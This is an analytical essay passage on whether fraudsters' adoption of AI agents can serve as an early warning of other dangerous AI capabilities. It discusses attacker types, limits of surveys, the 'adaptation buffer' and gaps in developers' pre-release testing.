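Widespread use in fraud can be strong evidence that a general AI capability has become cheap and usable. Suppose scam centres in several countries replaced most of their callers with AI agents and earned as much as before. The agents would have to hold long conversations, remember what victims had told them and cost less than the workers they replaced. Other people could probably then rent or build equally reliable agents. Defenders could reasonably expect attackers to use such agents wherever an attack consists mainly of long digital tasks, but they would need separate evidence about whether the agents had any specialist knowledge the attack required.

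Fraudsters may not adopt an AI capability because they have no use for it. For example, an AI system could become excellent at solving laboratory problems and still be of no use to romance scammers. Other groups may also have access to capabilities that fraudsters lack, as the NCSC expected of highly capable states in its 2025 assessment.

Missing a few capable groups hardly matters when measuring fraud, but it matters a great deal for a catastrophe. Imagine 10,000 ordinary criminals who have no chance of causing a catastrophe, and ten secret groups that each have a 1% chance of causing one in a given year. A survey that covers every ordinary criminal would include 99.9% of the people involved and find nothing. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is:

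1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The survey's result would be the same if the ten groups didn't exist, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the catastrophic risk, however completely the survey covers fraud.

Chan and colleagues recommend measuring separately how much AI helps each type of attacker. Lone attackers mainly gain information and still have to do the practical work. Organised groups can divide the skills and equipment among their members. Insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain least in relative terms because they are already capable, but a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more. Fraud markets reveal almost nothing about any of these attackers.

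Tests of the models themselves have a similar weakness. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, a question that watching scammers would not have helped settle.

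### The case for and against using fraud as an early sign

Fraud is one of the few harmful uses of AI that happens often enough to study. The FBI receives about a million complaints a year, while no AI-assisted pandemic is known. Legal limits and secrecy also restrict research on weapons, so researchers often must use harmless substitute tasks, whereas fraudsters use AI against real people who are trying not to lose money. Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release test scores don't reliably predict what a model does in practice, and studying fraud can help show how the two differ.

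Continued spending on a tool is more credible evidence that it works than praise on a forum, because a business that keeps paying for a useless tool will eventually run out of money. Fraud also takes place in many countries and languages. If Russian-speaking sellers, South-East Asian scam centres and West African romance scammers all began relying on the same kind of agent within a few months, a local fashion or a burst of press coverage would be unlikely to explain it.

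The argument against using fraud as a leading indicator of other dangerous capabilities is that fraudsters have different goals and face different obstacles from other attackers. A fraudster wants a living victim, a steady income and a way to launder it, while someone planning mass murder doesn't need customers or profits and may need to succeed only once. AI fraud could therefore fall because of stricter bank checks, or rise because of a new way to launder money, without any change in how hard other attacks are.

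The case for treating fraud as a leading indicator is stronger for impersonation, because the people, tools and obstacles largely overlap. For biological weapons, the objections are close to decisive. Intrusion falls between the two. Fraudsters' use of reliable agents should raise concern about intrusion, but their failure to use them should give little reassurance to a power company worried about foreign states.

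### How much time the signal leaves

A warning is useful only if people still have time to act on it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability appears in the most advanced models and when it becomes widely available. The first developer to reach a level of capability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching that level then falls quickly. Toner notes that within a couple of years, a model at that level may run on a powerful laptop. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the buffer can be short.

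*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how society could use this time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent, rather than trying to stop the spread. Toner's examples include training critical infrastructure operators, stockpiling protective equipment and improving checks on synthetic DNA orders. Most of these take months or years.

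Much of the buffer will probably have passed before fraud provides a signal. Suppose a closed model first shows a worrying ability in January, and an open-weight model matches it in October. If fraudsters get access to the closed model in June, and analysts are confident by September that fraudsters are using it regularly, defenders have only one of the nine months left. A test by the developer in January could have given them all nine.

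Developers have already given one such warning. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a level of biological ability that called for stronger safeguards. Lawfare called this a "leading indicator" of widely available models with dangerous capabilities. The laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit for beginners, so the warning could look like a false alarm. But if Rodriguez and colleagues are right that later models have stopped making important mistakes, it may have been an early sign of a real danger.

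Developers' tests can miss gradual change, however. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether the company's new model gave beginners more help in planning a biological attack than Kimi K3, which was already available. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result. Comparing each model with an existing one is a sensible way to judge the effect of a single release. But if every new model gave 10% more help than the last, eight releases would more than double the help available, though no single comparison would look alarming. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation.

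Fraud markets might be most useful when an ability spreads without a new model. Toner raises the possibility that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking. A forecast based on release dates would miss this. Fraudsters who heard about the technique would have good reason to try it that week, and some would probably start selling it.
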